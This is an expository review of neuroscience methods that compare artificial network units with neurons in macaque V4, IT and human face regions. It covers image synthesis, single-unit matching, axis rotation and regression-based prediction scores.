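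Each step of the search therefore changes the image along a weighted mixture of the gradients of AlexNet's units. If the neuron responds to something that none of those units detect, the search will never move towards it. The synthetic image is built from network features, which matters when interpreting any resemblance to a network's feature visualisation.

Researchers can avoid borrowing features by training the whole model on neural data. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, did this for 355 neurons in V1 of anaesthetised macaques. Their network had two convolutional layers and learned from responses to only 270 small natural images. On images it had not seen, the noise-corrected correlation between its predictions and the recorded firing rates averaged 0.56, and 0.69 for neurons that fired more than five spikes per second.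 Such predictions can still be far off, and a search for the image with the highest predicted response will tend to find images for which the model overestimates the response.

### Driving one V4 site, with and without the others

Bashivan and colleagues set two goals. The first, "stretch", was to make one site fire faster than it had for any of the 640 original images. They started from random pixels and took 700 gradient steps, repeating this from five starting points to get five images for each site. The five images for each site looked similar to one another and different from those for other sites.

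The second goal was to drive one site while keeping every other recorded site at its baseline, defined as its response to random pixels. The researchers called this a "one-hot" population state. One way to express it is to maximise

$$\hat r_t(x) - \lambda\sum_{j\neq t}\big|\hat r_j(x)-b_j\big|$$

where *t* is the target site, *b* is the baseline of each other site, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises activity elsewhere.

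The monkeys saw the synthetic images on later days, when an electrode might have been picking up different neurons. To check for this, the researchers showed the same 25 images every day and kept only sites whose responses to them correlated at 0.8 or more across days. They also used these images to put each day's firing rates on a common scale. The results below combine the 62 reliable sites from the two monkeys.

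| Goal | Search failed in the model | Target passed 95% of its previous maximum | Target passed its previous maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | 3 of 62 | 54 of 62 | 41 of 62 |
| One-hot population | 21 of 62 | 33 of 62 | 19 of 62 |

Stretching worked at about two thirds of sites. At another 18, the model predicted that its images would raise the response, but none of the five took the site past its previous maximum. That maximum came from 640 images of rendered objects, so it was easier to exceed than the phrase "beyond naturally occurring levels" in the 2019 abstract suggests. A larger collection might have contained a photograph that drove some of these sites harder, as with Xiao and Kreiman's goldfish unit.

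The one-hot row describes only the target sites, not how quiet the other sites stayed, so 19 of 62 is not a success rate for population control. Off-target activity was generally lower with these images than with the stretch images, though it did not fall to baseline everywhere. The target often still responded strongly. In 2018 Bashivan and colleagues described the independent control as partial. In their 2019 article they reported independent control of whole populations of V4 sites, even those with overlapping receptive fields, but still called the method imperfect and predicted that more accurate models would give better control.

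A better model may not always help. Most of the sites had overlapping receptive fields, and if two of them also respond to the same features, no image can drive one and leave the other at baseline. Some of the 21 searches may have failed because the model correctly predicted that the goal was impossible. For the stretch goal, in contrast, if a synthetic image drives a site less than predicted and the recording is stable, the model is wrong about that image.

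### Most exciting images for single neurons

Each electrode in Bashivan and colleagues' study may have recorded more than one neuron, so a complicated synthetic image might combine the preferences of several simpler neurons. A different team tested this in V4 with thin 32-channel probes, which let them separate the spikes of individual neurons. They recorded more than 1,200 neurons in two macaques over 100 sessions, showing at least 9,000 greyscale photographs in each session. Their model used an intermediate layer of an adversarially robust network, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the neurons' average responses to test images.

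In each of 24 sessions with one monkey, the team completed the whole loop within a day. They recorded responses to about 9,000 photographs, fitted the model, picked the six neurons it predicted best, and synthesised images for them while the probe stayed in place. They compared each synthetic image with seven photograph patches matched to it in size, position and contrast. These were the patches that the model ranked highest for that neuron out of 5,000 photographs. Across the 55 neurons the team could follow reliably, the synthetic images evoked stronger responses than the matched patches. So a single V4 neuron can prefer a complicated image, and such a preference need not come from signals mixing at the electrode.

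This comparison is stricter than one with 640 unselected images. Its weakness is that the neurons' responses to their own best natural patches differed only slightly from their responses to images synthesised for other neurons in the same session. Either those patches were not very specific to the neuron, or neighbouring neurons had similar preferences.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. The team showed 25 observers two sets of most exciting images, one from neurons on the same probe and one from neurons recorded in different sessions, and asked which set looked more consistent. Observers picked the same-probe set 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. They were laboratory members who already knew what such images were, but an automatic measure of image similarity gave a similar result. Because the probes ran roughly at right angles to the surface of the cortex, the result fits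 a columnar arrangement, in which neurons above and below each other share preferences. But even among sessions with more than 12 neurons and the most accurate models, only about half showed a reliable effect. Other recent recordings, made with Neuropixels probes, found scattered clusters for shape and texture instead of columns.

The team also sorted the images by similarity and found 17 groups, with themes such as fur, grids, comb-like patterns and eye-like circles. Many resembled feature visualisations from early and middle layers of InceptionV1, another image-labelling network. They suggested that the brain and the network may use similar strategies.

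Part of this resemblance comes from the method. Every gradient step passed through a network trained to label ImageNet photographs, and InceptionV1 learned the same task. Two such networks are likely to share features, so an image built from one will tend to look like a visualisation from the other. The recordings show that the images work on real neurons, so the features have some relevance to V4. But the comparison with InceptionV1 was made by eye, and the experiment had no control for how much a synthetic image would resemble a network visualisation if the neuron had quite different preferences.

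### The images that drive a neuron least

A fitted model can also be used to find the images that lower a neuron's predicted response the most. This would be hard to do with a live evolutionary search, because a firing rate can't go below zero and spike counts close to zero contain little information about which image suppresses the neuron more.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses models of 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons to look at both ends of each neuron's range of responses. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues synthesised a most and a least exciting image for each neuron. They also ran 1.2 million photographs through the models to find those with the highest and lowest predicted responses. They gave all the images the same overall contrast within the receptive field, since otherwise the least exciting image might have been nearly blank.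 They note that this doesn't entirely rule out effects of contrast.

Some neurons respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Others fire steadily even when the screen is grey, and images can raise or lower their rate. The researchers separated the two kinds by the skewness of their predicted responses, which is high when a few images evoke far more activity than the others. The neurons formed a continuum, so the researchers chose a cutoff of 2 for convenience. Of the 205 V4 neurons, 168 were in the less selective group.

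The researchers also ranked a set of computer-rendered scenes by each neuron's predicted response. For the less selective neurons, the ten least activating scenes resembled each other about as much as the ten most activating ones did. One kind of contour or texture might excite a V4 neuron while another suppressed it. In V1, the least exciting images differed from the most exciting ones in orientation, fineness of the stripes, or texture. For comparison, the researchers simulated Hubel and Wiesel's two cell types, simple and complex. The simple cell was least active for stripes at its preferred angle but in the wrong position, and the complex cell had no consistent least activating pattern. Neither simulated cell reproduced the variety found with the V1 models.

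To see whether real neurons behave this way, the researchers used the recorded responses to the test images, which the models had not been trained on. For each neuron, they took the test image with the lowest predicted response. In the less selective neurons, that image tended to evoke a response below the rate for a grey screen. In the more selective neurons, the recorded responses to that image were spread over the whole range. Most images leave those neurons near their resting rate, so no image is clearly the worst.

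The researchers also checked the synthetic images with a second, separately trained model, which for V4 had a different architecture and learned entirely from neural data. It also predicted extreme responses to these images. This makes it less likely that the images reflect a quirk of one network, although both models learned from recordings of the same neurons. The monkeys never saw the synthetic least exciting images, so the evidence for those is weaker than for the most exciting images.

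### Why one image is not a neuron's tuning

If a V4 neuron's most activating image summed up its tuning, one could predict the neuron's response to a new picture from the picture's similarity to that image. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues tested something close to this. They used DreamSim, a network tuned to match human judgements of similarity, to compare about 200,000 computer-rendered scenes with the neuron's most and least activating images. They then fitted the model neuron's response to each scene as a weighted sum of the two similarities.

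In the less selective V4 neurons, similarity to the most activating image and similarity to the least activating image together explained 23% of the variance on average. Replacing both reference images with random ones cut this to 4%, and replacing either one alone also reduced it reliably. The least activating image therefore contains information that the most activating one lacks. In the more selective neurons, the two similarities explained 13% of the variance, and the least activating image added almost nothing.

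The study found pairs of neurons that shared a most activating image but were suppressed by different things. Someone comparing only their preferred images would mistake them for duplicates, and the same mistake is possible when pairing a neuron with a network unit. Even together, the most and least activating images explained only 23% of the variance in the less selective neurons. The crude similarity measure and linear fit probably account for some of the unexplained variance, but the two images still fall far short of describing the neurons' tuning.

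Tuning also doesn't fall off evenly around the peak. In mouse V1, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compares two kinds of change to a neuron's most exciting image. The researchers synthesised varied images that should keep the neuron active, and made control images by changing the most exciting image in random directions. The controls were closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images, but they evoked only 55% as much activity in the mice. A neuron's response can stay high after a large change of one kind and drop after a small change of another, and a single image can't show which changes reduce it.

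### Visualisations that say little about ordinary images

A synthetic image may also activate a unit strongly for reasons that have little to do with how the unit responds to photographs, a problem researchers have studied mainly in artificial networks. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed this first by building networks in which the synthetic images for a unit are completely unrelated to how it responds to photographs.

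In one construction, researchers added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that included a classifier, which distinguished photographs from feature visualisations with 99.5% accuracy. The altered unit copied a feather-detecting unit when the input was a photograph and a donut-detecting unit when it was a visualisation in progress. Visualising the unit would therefore show donuts, although on photographs it responded only to feathers. The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

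In their second construction, which needed no classifier, they added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until activation exceeds any level that natural images produce. Feature visualisation pushes activation far above that level, so it switches on the added units, which then determine what the image looks like. All 512 units in one layer had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

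Nobody has altered a monkey's V4 in this way, but the second construction shows why success at the stretch goal does not establish what a neuron does in ordinary vision. A stretch image succeeds by driving the neuron beyond its responses to the experimenter's natural images, and mechanisms that those images hardly engage could contribute to the stronger response.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. They compared how photographs of a class and the visualisation for that class activated each layer, using a scale on which two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two of different classes scored 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, so the activations for a "cat" visualisation were no more similar to those for a photograph of a cat than the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. The similarity rose in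 the last third. The test covered only one visualisation method and only units in the last layer. A visualisation could reasonably differ from photographs in its fine detail, but this less easily explains the low similarity in the middle layers, which respond to things like textures and parts of objects.

They also proved a general limit. Let *f* be a unit's activation as a function of the image, and suppose one knows the images that give its highest and lowest values, together with those two values. Guessing the midpoint for every other image can never be wrong by more than half the range. For arbitrary functions, and also for neural networks, no prediction rule *D* based on these four facts can guarantee anything better. There is always another function *f′* with the same extremes for which

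$$\sup_x \big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_{\max}-f_{\min})$$

The reason is simple. One can hold the peak and the lowest point fixed and change the function everywhere else.

The theorem is about worst-case functions, which real neurons are not. The 23% that Karantzas, Franke and colleagues explained with two extreme images is low, but well above the 4% from random images. It depends on their added assumption that similar-looking images evoke similar responses. Geirhos and colleagues' own results partly allow for this. If a function is known to change slowly enough from image to image, its extremes can show whether the response to a new image will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Experimenters have to measure how slowly a V4 neuron's response changes.

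Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at natural images as well. Studies of neurons often do some of this already. Ponce and colleagues tested whether similarity to an evolved image predicted responses to photographs, and the dual-feature study shows the most activating photographs next to the synthetic images. But the same model selected both sets of images in the dual-feature study, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

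### Comparison with evolutionary search

The model-based route uses recording time more efficiently. An XDream search takes one to three hours for a single site. In the single-neuron V4 experiments, 9,000 photographs at 120 milliseconds each took 18 minutes to show, plus breaks, and the researchers recorded responses from every neuron on the probe in that time. Fitting the model took about two minutes. The researchers could then synthesise as many images as they liked, from any starting point, without the monkey. Afterwards, they had to find the same neurons again. Of the 82 neurons whose spikes they could match between the two halves of the experiment, 27 failed a check that they still responded to photographs in the same way.

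An evolutionary search like that of Wang and Ponce, who scored each image on one presentation, will sometimes rank images in the wrong order because the neuron's responses are noisy. A model combines thousands of these responses into one smooth function, so its gradient has no trial-to-trial noise, but its errors are systematic. If the model overestimates the response to some pattern, every search will be drawn to that pattern, and starting again from different random pixels won't help.

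Both methods favour some images over others. XDream depends on its generator, although Rose and colleagues point out that codes not used in the generator's training can produce arbitrary pictures that don't look like any object. A model-based search changes pixels directly, so no generator restricts it. It is limited by the features of the underlying network and any rules the researcher adds to keep the image reasonable, such as a cap on contrast or a slight blur after each step. Either method could miss an unusual preference. But because the neuron itself scores the images in an evolutionary search, that search can find a feature that no network unit represents, if the generator happens to produce it.

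An evolved image comes with a measured response from the neuron, whatever one thinks of the generator. A most exciting image synthesised through a fitted model is evidence only about the model until it is shown to the neuron. Recording the neuron's response gives the experimenter the same kind of measurement and also tests the model on an image unlike those it was fitted to. An evolutionary search can't provide this test because it makes no prediction to check.

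## Matching one unit to one neuron

People judged the resemblance between V4 neurons' most exciting images and InceptionV1's feature visualisations by eye. Researchers can make a more literal comparison with recorded responses, by showing a monkey and a network the same images and looking for a single unit whose activation rises and falls with one neuron's firing rate. Arend, Han and colleagues (2018) did this for 256 recording sites and 14 networks in *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons*.

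### The best unit for each site

The 2,560 greyscale images showed objects from eight categories, including animals, cars and faces, in widely varying positions, sizes and poses on unrelated backgrounds. The responses came from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, in recordings that Majaj and colleagues had also used. For each site, the researchers found the network unit whose activations had the highest correlation with the site's responses. The network's score for an area was the median of these correlations across the area's sites.

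NASNet-large, one of the most accurate of the 14 networks at labelling photographs, scored 0.62 for V4 and 0.43 for IT. So its best unit accounted for about 39% of a typical V4 site's variation across images, and 19% of a typical IT site's. ResNet-152 did slightly better on V4.

The order of the layers roughly followed the order of the brain areas. In all 14 networks, the layer that best matched V4 came before the layer that best matched IT. But the best-matching units were scattered throughout the network, and scores fell noticeably when the researchers restricted the search to one layer.

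They also checked which part of the image each matched unit was most sensitive to. They had mapped the V4 sites' receptive fields separately, by flashing a small white square at 64 locations. In all ten examples they show, the unit was most sensitive to the part of the image that contained the site's receptive field, although they had picked the unit by correlation alone. This makes it unlikely that the matches are accidents, but some of the correlation may come simply from this shared location. A site and a unit that respond to the same part of the image will tend to respond together whenever an object appears there, even if they detect different features.

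The matched units and the neurons carried some of the same information about categories. Arend and colleagues trained a classifier to name an image's category from the units matched to IT, then tested it on the IT sites' responses. It named the right category 38% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

"One-to-one" is too strong a description of these pairs. Each electrode picked up between one and three neurons, so the researchers refer to sites rather than neurons. Many sites were also paired with units from the same feature map, the set of units that apply one filter at different positions. The caveat Arend and colleagues stress most is that they used the same images to choose each pair and to score it.

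### How much of the best correlation is luck

Suppose each unit produced random numbers, independent of the neuron and of the other units. Over *n* images, the correlation between the neuron and one such unit would usually be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, or 0.02 for 2,560 images. But the best of a million such units would correlate with the neuron much more strongly than a typical one.

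After subtracting its mean and scaling it to length one, a list of *n* responses is a direction in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions. The correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their directions. The chance that a random unit's correlation with the neuron exceeds *r* is therefore the share of all directions that lie within a certain angle of the neuron's, which is approximately

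$$P(r) \approx \frac{(1-r^2)^{(n-2)/2}}{r\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

If a million units gave random outputs, their best correlation with a neuron should be near the value of *r* that a single unit has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding. That value is 0.09 for 2,560 images and 0.62 for 50. With 50 images, the best of a million random number generators would therefore have matched V4 as well as NASNet-large did with 2,560.

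As a control, Arend and colleagues used a network with layers of the same size whose units gave random, normally distributed outputs. By the formula, such a network should score about 0.1 even with 20 million units, far below the scores of 0.43 and 0.62.

Real units are not independent. Neighbouring units in a convolutional layer receive almost the same pixels, so a million of them provide far fewer than a million separate chances of a match, and the best purely accidental correlation should be lower than with random numbers. But real units, like neurons, respond to the pictures. Both may respond more to a large, high-contrast object than to a small, faint one, and this alone could produce a correlation well above 0.1. Random numbers don't depend on the pictures, so the control can't measure how much of the score comes from such generic similarities. An untrained network with the same architecture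 would be a better control.

Choosing the unit that best matches a neuron also inflates a real correlation, because chance partly determines which of many similar units scores highest. With 2,560 images, the sampling error on a correlation of 0.43 is about 0.016, so the inflation is probably a few hundredths. For AlexNet, Arend and colleagues chose the pairs using some of the images and scored them on the rest. The scores levelled off as they used more images to choose the pairs, which suggests that the image set was large enough for that network.

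They did not report the same check for the larger networks, which have more candidate units and so more chances to score high by luck. They also found that networks that label photographs more accurately had higher scores, but the most accurate networks tend to be large, so this finding is harder to interpret without that check.

### Testing units with a V4 experimenter's shapes

A correlation over thousands of pictures doesn't show what a neuron and a unit have in common. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, instead tested the units of AlexNet the way an experimenter tests neurons, using simple shapes that an earlier study had shown to 109 V4 neurons. The set had 51 shapes, each at up to eight rotations, for a total of 362 images.

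Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The standard description of this tuning gives each piece of outline a score that depends on its curvature *c* and its angular position *a* around the object's centre:

$$\exp\left[-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right]$$

The two μs are the neuron's preferred curvature and position, and the two σs set how far a piece of outline can depart from them before the score drops. The researchers fitted this curvature model to AlexNet's 22,096 distinct units, counting each repeated filter once.

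The model fitted many units about as well as it fitted good V4 neurons. One unit in the second convolutional layer responded most to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left, and its responses correlated with the model's predictions at 0.78, similar to the values for the best-fitted V4 neurons. In an untrained AlexNet, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the upper range of the trained network. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses across the shapes, 99% of units fell below 0.07, so the model can't fit just any set of responses.

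The unit that preferred points at the upper left failed the next test, which was whether it kept its order of preference when shapes moved within the receptive field, as V4 neurons mostly do. When the shapes were 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, but its responses barely correlated with its responses to the same shapes at the centre. It was also most active for photographs with lines at one angle, whether or not the lines belonged to an object's edge. It had seemed to prefer points because a shape with long edges meeting at the upper left contains such lines.

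Units in later layers tolerated shifts better, but the typical unit came close to or surpassed the typical V4 neuron only in the last four layers. The untrained network was much less tolerant, so the tolerance does not come only from repeating filters across the image.

Pospisil and colleagues also looked at which photographs most strongly drove the units that most resembled V4 neurons. In the third to fifth convolutional layers, these photographs often contained a suitable piece of an object's boundary. One unit responded to the rounded lower edges of light objects, particularly dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the last layers, the shapes were poor stimuli. The best photograph drove the most V4-like output units more than eight times as strongly as the best shape, compared with about twice as strongly in the second to fourth layers. Curvature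 is probably only part of what those late units respond to, and a comparison restricted to white shapes on black would miss the rest. Nobody knows how much the same problem applies to V4 neurons, and Pospisil and colleagues ask whether neurons that seem to encode curvature might also be selective for the texture or colour of particular objects.

Finally, the researchers matched units to neurons directly. With 362 images and 22,096 independent random units, the best unit would reach a correlation of about 0.2 by chance, so they used cross-validation, choosing the unit on some of the shapes and testing it on others. The best single unit predicted responses better than the curvature model for 53 of the 109 neurons and worse for the other 56. The difference was statistically reliable for only 21 neurons, which split almost evenly between the two. This is a good result for AlexNet, which had never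 seen these shapes in training. But the units mostly captured tuning that neuroscientists had already described. After the researchers removed what the curvature model explained, the best unit's median correlation with the remaining responses was 0.29.

### Face neurons and a network that separates features

AlexNet learns to name objects, and nothing in its training encourages a unit to stand for one recognisable property. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, used a network, the β-VAE, whose training does. It compresses each image *x* into a short list of numbers *z* and then rebuilds the image from the list. Training maximises

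$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises lists that differ from a standard in which every number varies independently, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a large β, the network tends to disentangle the images, so that each unit encodes a separate property. In a network trained on faces, for example, changing one unit might alter only the hairstyle, and changing another only the smile.

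These labels are less precise than they sound. The researchers showed 300 people how each of 11 units changed a face and offered 17 descriptions to choose from. On average, 32% of people chose the same description for a unit, compared with 12% expected by chance.

The data came from 159 well-isolated neurons in AM, a face patch near the front of IT, in two macaques that viewed 2,100 faces. To test for one-to-one matches, Higgins and colleagues predicted each neuron's responses from all the network's units, using a regression that pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Their alignment score is high if one unit has nearly all the weight and low if the weight is spread evenly across units.

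The highest possible score is 1, but real neurons don't reach it when they take the place of the network's units, because several neurons in the population have similar tuning. Random groups of 10 to 50 neurons scored no higher than the β-VAE. The β-VAE also scored higher than every other model the researchers tried, including a large face-recognition network and a hand-built description of faces called the active appearance model. Across 400 β-VAEs with different settings, those that separated the features better also aligned better with the neurons (a correlation of 0.96).

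Alignment measures how the weight is distributed among the units, not how much of a neuron's response the model explains. If one unit explained 2% of a neuron's variance and the others explained nothing, the neuron would still score close to 1. Higgins and colleagues therefore also looked at explained variance. For about 10% of the neurons, a single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the best active appearance model. For the other 90%, the best β-VAE unit explained half as much or less, even if it matched the neuron far better than the other β-VAE units did.

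The researchers also used the matches to reconstruct faces. They kept 62 faces out of the network's training, estimated its units' activations from one matched neuron each, and used the network to turn the estimates into pictures. With 12 neurons, the pictures resembled the faces the monkeys had seen. Two similar networks without the extra pressure to separate features needed 27 and 30 neurons for their best results. The matched neurons therefore carry usable information about new faces, at least faces like these, which were frontal, centred, evenly lit and without strong expressions.

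A β-VAE trained on such a set finds only some of the ways faces differ. Higgins and colleagues found at least twice as many separate properties with a more suitable collection of faces. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, which applied a similar network to human face-processing regions, reports that the network's units did not seem to capture details such as the relative size and position of the eyes or nose. Earlier recordings had found monkey neurons that respond to such details.

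### When a neuron and a unit share a label

Researchers often compare labels instead of pairing individual units with individual neurons. They call a neuron a face cell if it responds more to faces than to other objects, apply the same test to a network's units, and treat the two groups as counterparts. This test is easy to pass. Higgins and colleagues accepted neurons that responded about twice as strongly to faces as to other things. A neuron that fires 20 spikes to every face and 9 to everything else would pass, and so would one that fires 40 to a few faces and none to anything else.

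A label can cover equally different units in a network. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (2022), Wang, Cao and colleagues showed a face-recognition network 500 pictures of 50 celebrities and called a unit identity-selective if its activation differed reliably between people. They found such units in every layer, including the earliest ones, where simple differences in contrast, wrinkles or make-up may have been enough to tell the celebrities apart. They also report that the network's units represented facial features in a similar way to neurons they had recorded in monkeys and people, but the label did not depend on that similarity.

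Face cells in macaques are tuned to more than faces. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded how cells in and around the face patches responded to hundreds of objects. The cells responded more to some non-face objects than to others, and each cell's pattern of responses to these objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Features from networks trained on objects in general accounted for this relationship, but colour and simple shape did not. Vinken and colleagues conclude that a face cell has a preferred direction in a general space of object features, and that faces lie far along it.

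On this view, a face unit matches a face cell only if it also ranks the non-face objects in the same order.

Shi and colleagues found that face cells switch their tuning during the response, which limits this account to the early part. The cells' preferred directions for objects all pointed towards faces, which would help them detect faces, but their preferred directions for faces varied from cell to cell. Reconstructions of faces from the later responses contained more information about identity, according to The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*. So a unit could match a face cell's early responses to all kinds of objects and still fail to predict which faces the cell responds to later.

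The largest test of shared labels used human brain scans. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Murty (2026) compared 35 trained networks with scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. They studied three well-known regions, which respond most to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. They found the corresponding units in each network by showing it the pictures used to locate those regions in the scanner. A unit counted as a face unit only if it responded reliably more to faces than to each of the other categories.

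All the trained networks contained units selective for faces, bodies and scenes. None of 20 untrained networks did at the same strict threshold, which contradicts some earlier reports of face units in such networks. By the usual standard, the trained networks had reproduced the brain's categories.

Dipani and Murty then averaged the responses within each brain region and each group of units, and compared these averages photograph by photograph. After correction for noise, the typical correlation between one person's face region and another's was 0.98, and the body and scene regions agreed equally well. The best network's correlation with the human regions was lower than the correlation between people by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes. A network's face units often resembled the human face region less than the brain's body region did. Judging models against the agreement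 between brains is a demanding but fair standard, and *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) calls for it.

Some differences were easy to describe. The networks' face units distinguished human from animal faces more sharply than the human face region did. Their body units depended heavily on whether bare limbs were visible. The human scene region responded much less to scenes that contained people, and this effect was weaker in the networks' scene units. Testing the same network with a different set of pictures also identified very different units, so which units count as a network's "face units" depends partly on the test.

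These results concern averages, because each point in a brain scan pools the activity of a great many neurons. Such an average can be nearly identical in two people whose individual neurons differ. A single unit might still match a single macaque neuron while the average over all face units fails to match the human face region. But the study does show that labelling units "face units" is not enough to infer a match.

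Dipani and Murty also predicted the regions' responses from weighted sums of many units. Removing all the face, body and scene units from the network hardly affected the predictions, and using only those units made the predictions much worse. The information that predicts the face region's responses is therefore spread over many units that are not face units, so single units may not be the right things to compare.

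### Turning the axes

The activations of a layer with two units, *x* and *y*, place every image at a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, which gives two new units:

$$u=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}$$

No information has been lost, because *x* = (*u* + *v*)/√2. The distances between images are the same in both layers, and every weighted sum of *x* and *y* is also a weighted sum of *u* and *v*, so a comparison that allows any weighted sum can't distinguish the layers. A comparison of single units can. If a neuron copies *x* exactly, and *x* and *y* vary independently by the same amount, the neuron's correlation with *u* is only 0.71. In a layer of 100 such units, a random rotation would lower the neuron's best correlation with any single unit from 1 to about 0.25.

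If the features in a layer matter but the individual units don't, single-unit scores should stay about the same after a rotation, which mixes the units together. Arend and colleagues applied ten random rotations to the layers that best matched V4 and IT, and the scores were generally noticeably lower than for the original units. Higgins and colleagues mixed the neurons instead. When they replaced the 159 neurons with random weighted averages of them, the β-VAE's alignment dropped almost to the level of a random model.

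Both results suggest that the axes are not arbitrary, in the networks or in IT. In a network, the axes matter because the rule that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each unit separately, so rotating a layer before applying that rule would change the information passed to the next layer. Neurons also have a threshold below which they don't fire. But neither result means that most neurons have a counterpart. If a neuron's best correlation fell from 0.4 to 0.3 after a rotation, the original axes would be better than random ones, and most of the response would still be unexplained.

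Units can also mix features without being rotated. Suppose a unit responds equally to dogs' faces and car wheels. Its correlation with a neuron that responds only to wheels could be no higher than about 0.71, even if it detects wheels in exactly the same way. Mixing can also happen at the electrode. If a site sums two equally active neurons with unrelated tuning, a unit that copies one of them perfectly will correlate with the site at 0.71, or at 0.58 if the site sums three such neurons. A modest score in a study like that of Arend and colleagues could come from mixing in the unit, mixing at the electrode, or a real difference in what the unit and the neuron detect. Recording well-isolated neurons, as in the β-VAE study, rules out only mixing at the electrode.

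Researchers have recently revised their estimates of how much the units in language models mix concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that about 90% of the units in one open model have a single main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic (2026) found that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

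### Matching whole populations

Choosing the best unit for each site separately has another weakness, which is that every site may choose the same unit. One could forbid this by requiring each neuron to have its own partner, but that works only if there are as many units as neurons. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, relax the requirement by letting each neuron divide its match among several units. For *M* neurons and *N* units, the distance between the two populations is

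$$d=\sqrt{\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the list of neuron *i*'s responses to all the images, *y*ⱼ is the same for unit *j*, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight connecting them. Each neuron's weights must sum to 1/*M* and each unit's to 1/*N*. The minimum is over all nonnegative weights that meet these constraints. Rotating one population's axes generally changes the distance, so the measure remains sensitive to single-unit tuning.

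If one of three units copies a neuron and the other two copy a second neuron with different tuning, Arend and colleagues' method gives a perfect score, because each neuron has a perfect partner. Soft matching gives each neuron a total weight of one half and each unit a total weight of one third. Only one third of the first neuron's weight can be matched to its copy, and the remaining sixth must be matched to a unit with the wrong tuning, so the distance is greater than zero. Soft matching is therefore sensitive to how common each kind of tuning is, as well as to whether it occurs.

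That makes it well suited to comparing two networks, whose units are all available. It is less suited to comparing a network with the brain. A few electrode arrays record a small and uneven sample of IT, and the method must still give units that correspond to unrecorded neurons their share of the weight. A large distance could therefore reflect where the electrodes were placed.

Khosla, Williams, McDermott and Kanwisher (2024), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, used comparisons sensitive to single-unit tuning to test whether different brains and networks favour the same axes. If the axes were arbitrary, two networks could learn the same features and still have units that did not line up. In both vision and hearing, they found that brains and networks each consistently favoured certain axes, and that the axes of networks trained on natural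 images or sounds partly aligned with those in the cortex. They suggest that favouring certain axes reduces the wiring needed to read out information. Measures that accounted for the axes also distinguished competing models of the brain better than measures that ignored them.

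## Predicting a neuron from a whole layer of units

Most comparisons between networks and visual cortex test whether a weighted sum of many units in a layer responds like the neuron, rather than looking for a single unit that does. Dipani and Murty used such sums to predict the responses of brain regions. Prediction accuracy is the most common measure of how "brain-like" a network is.

### How to compute the score

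A researcher shows the same images to a monkey and a network, picks one layer of the network, and predicts a site's response to image *x* from the activations φₖ(*x*) of all the units in that layer:

$$\hat y(x) = b + \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x)$$

There are usually far more units than images, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the recorded responses perfectly, noise included, and most of them would predict new images badly. Ridge regression deals with this by choosing the weights that minimise

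$$\sum_{i}\big(y_i-\hat y(x_i)\big)^2+\alpha\sum_k w_k^2$$

The first sum is the error on the images used for fitting, and the second penalises large weights. A larger α makes the model less sensitive to both noise and real detail, so researchers try several values and keep the one that best predicts responses to images left out of the fit. Partial least squares, a common alternative, first reduces the layer to a few weighted combinations of units that vary with the neural responses.

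The researcher then predicts the responses to test images that played no part in the fitting. A site's score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation that noise allows:

$$s_n=\frac{\operatorname{corr}(y_n,\hat y_n)}{\sqrt{\rho_n}}$$

Here ρₙ is the site's reliability, its noise ceiling expressed as a share of variance. The network's score for a brain area is the median, or sometimes the mean, of these values over all sites.

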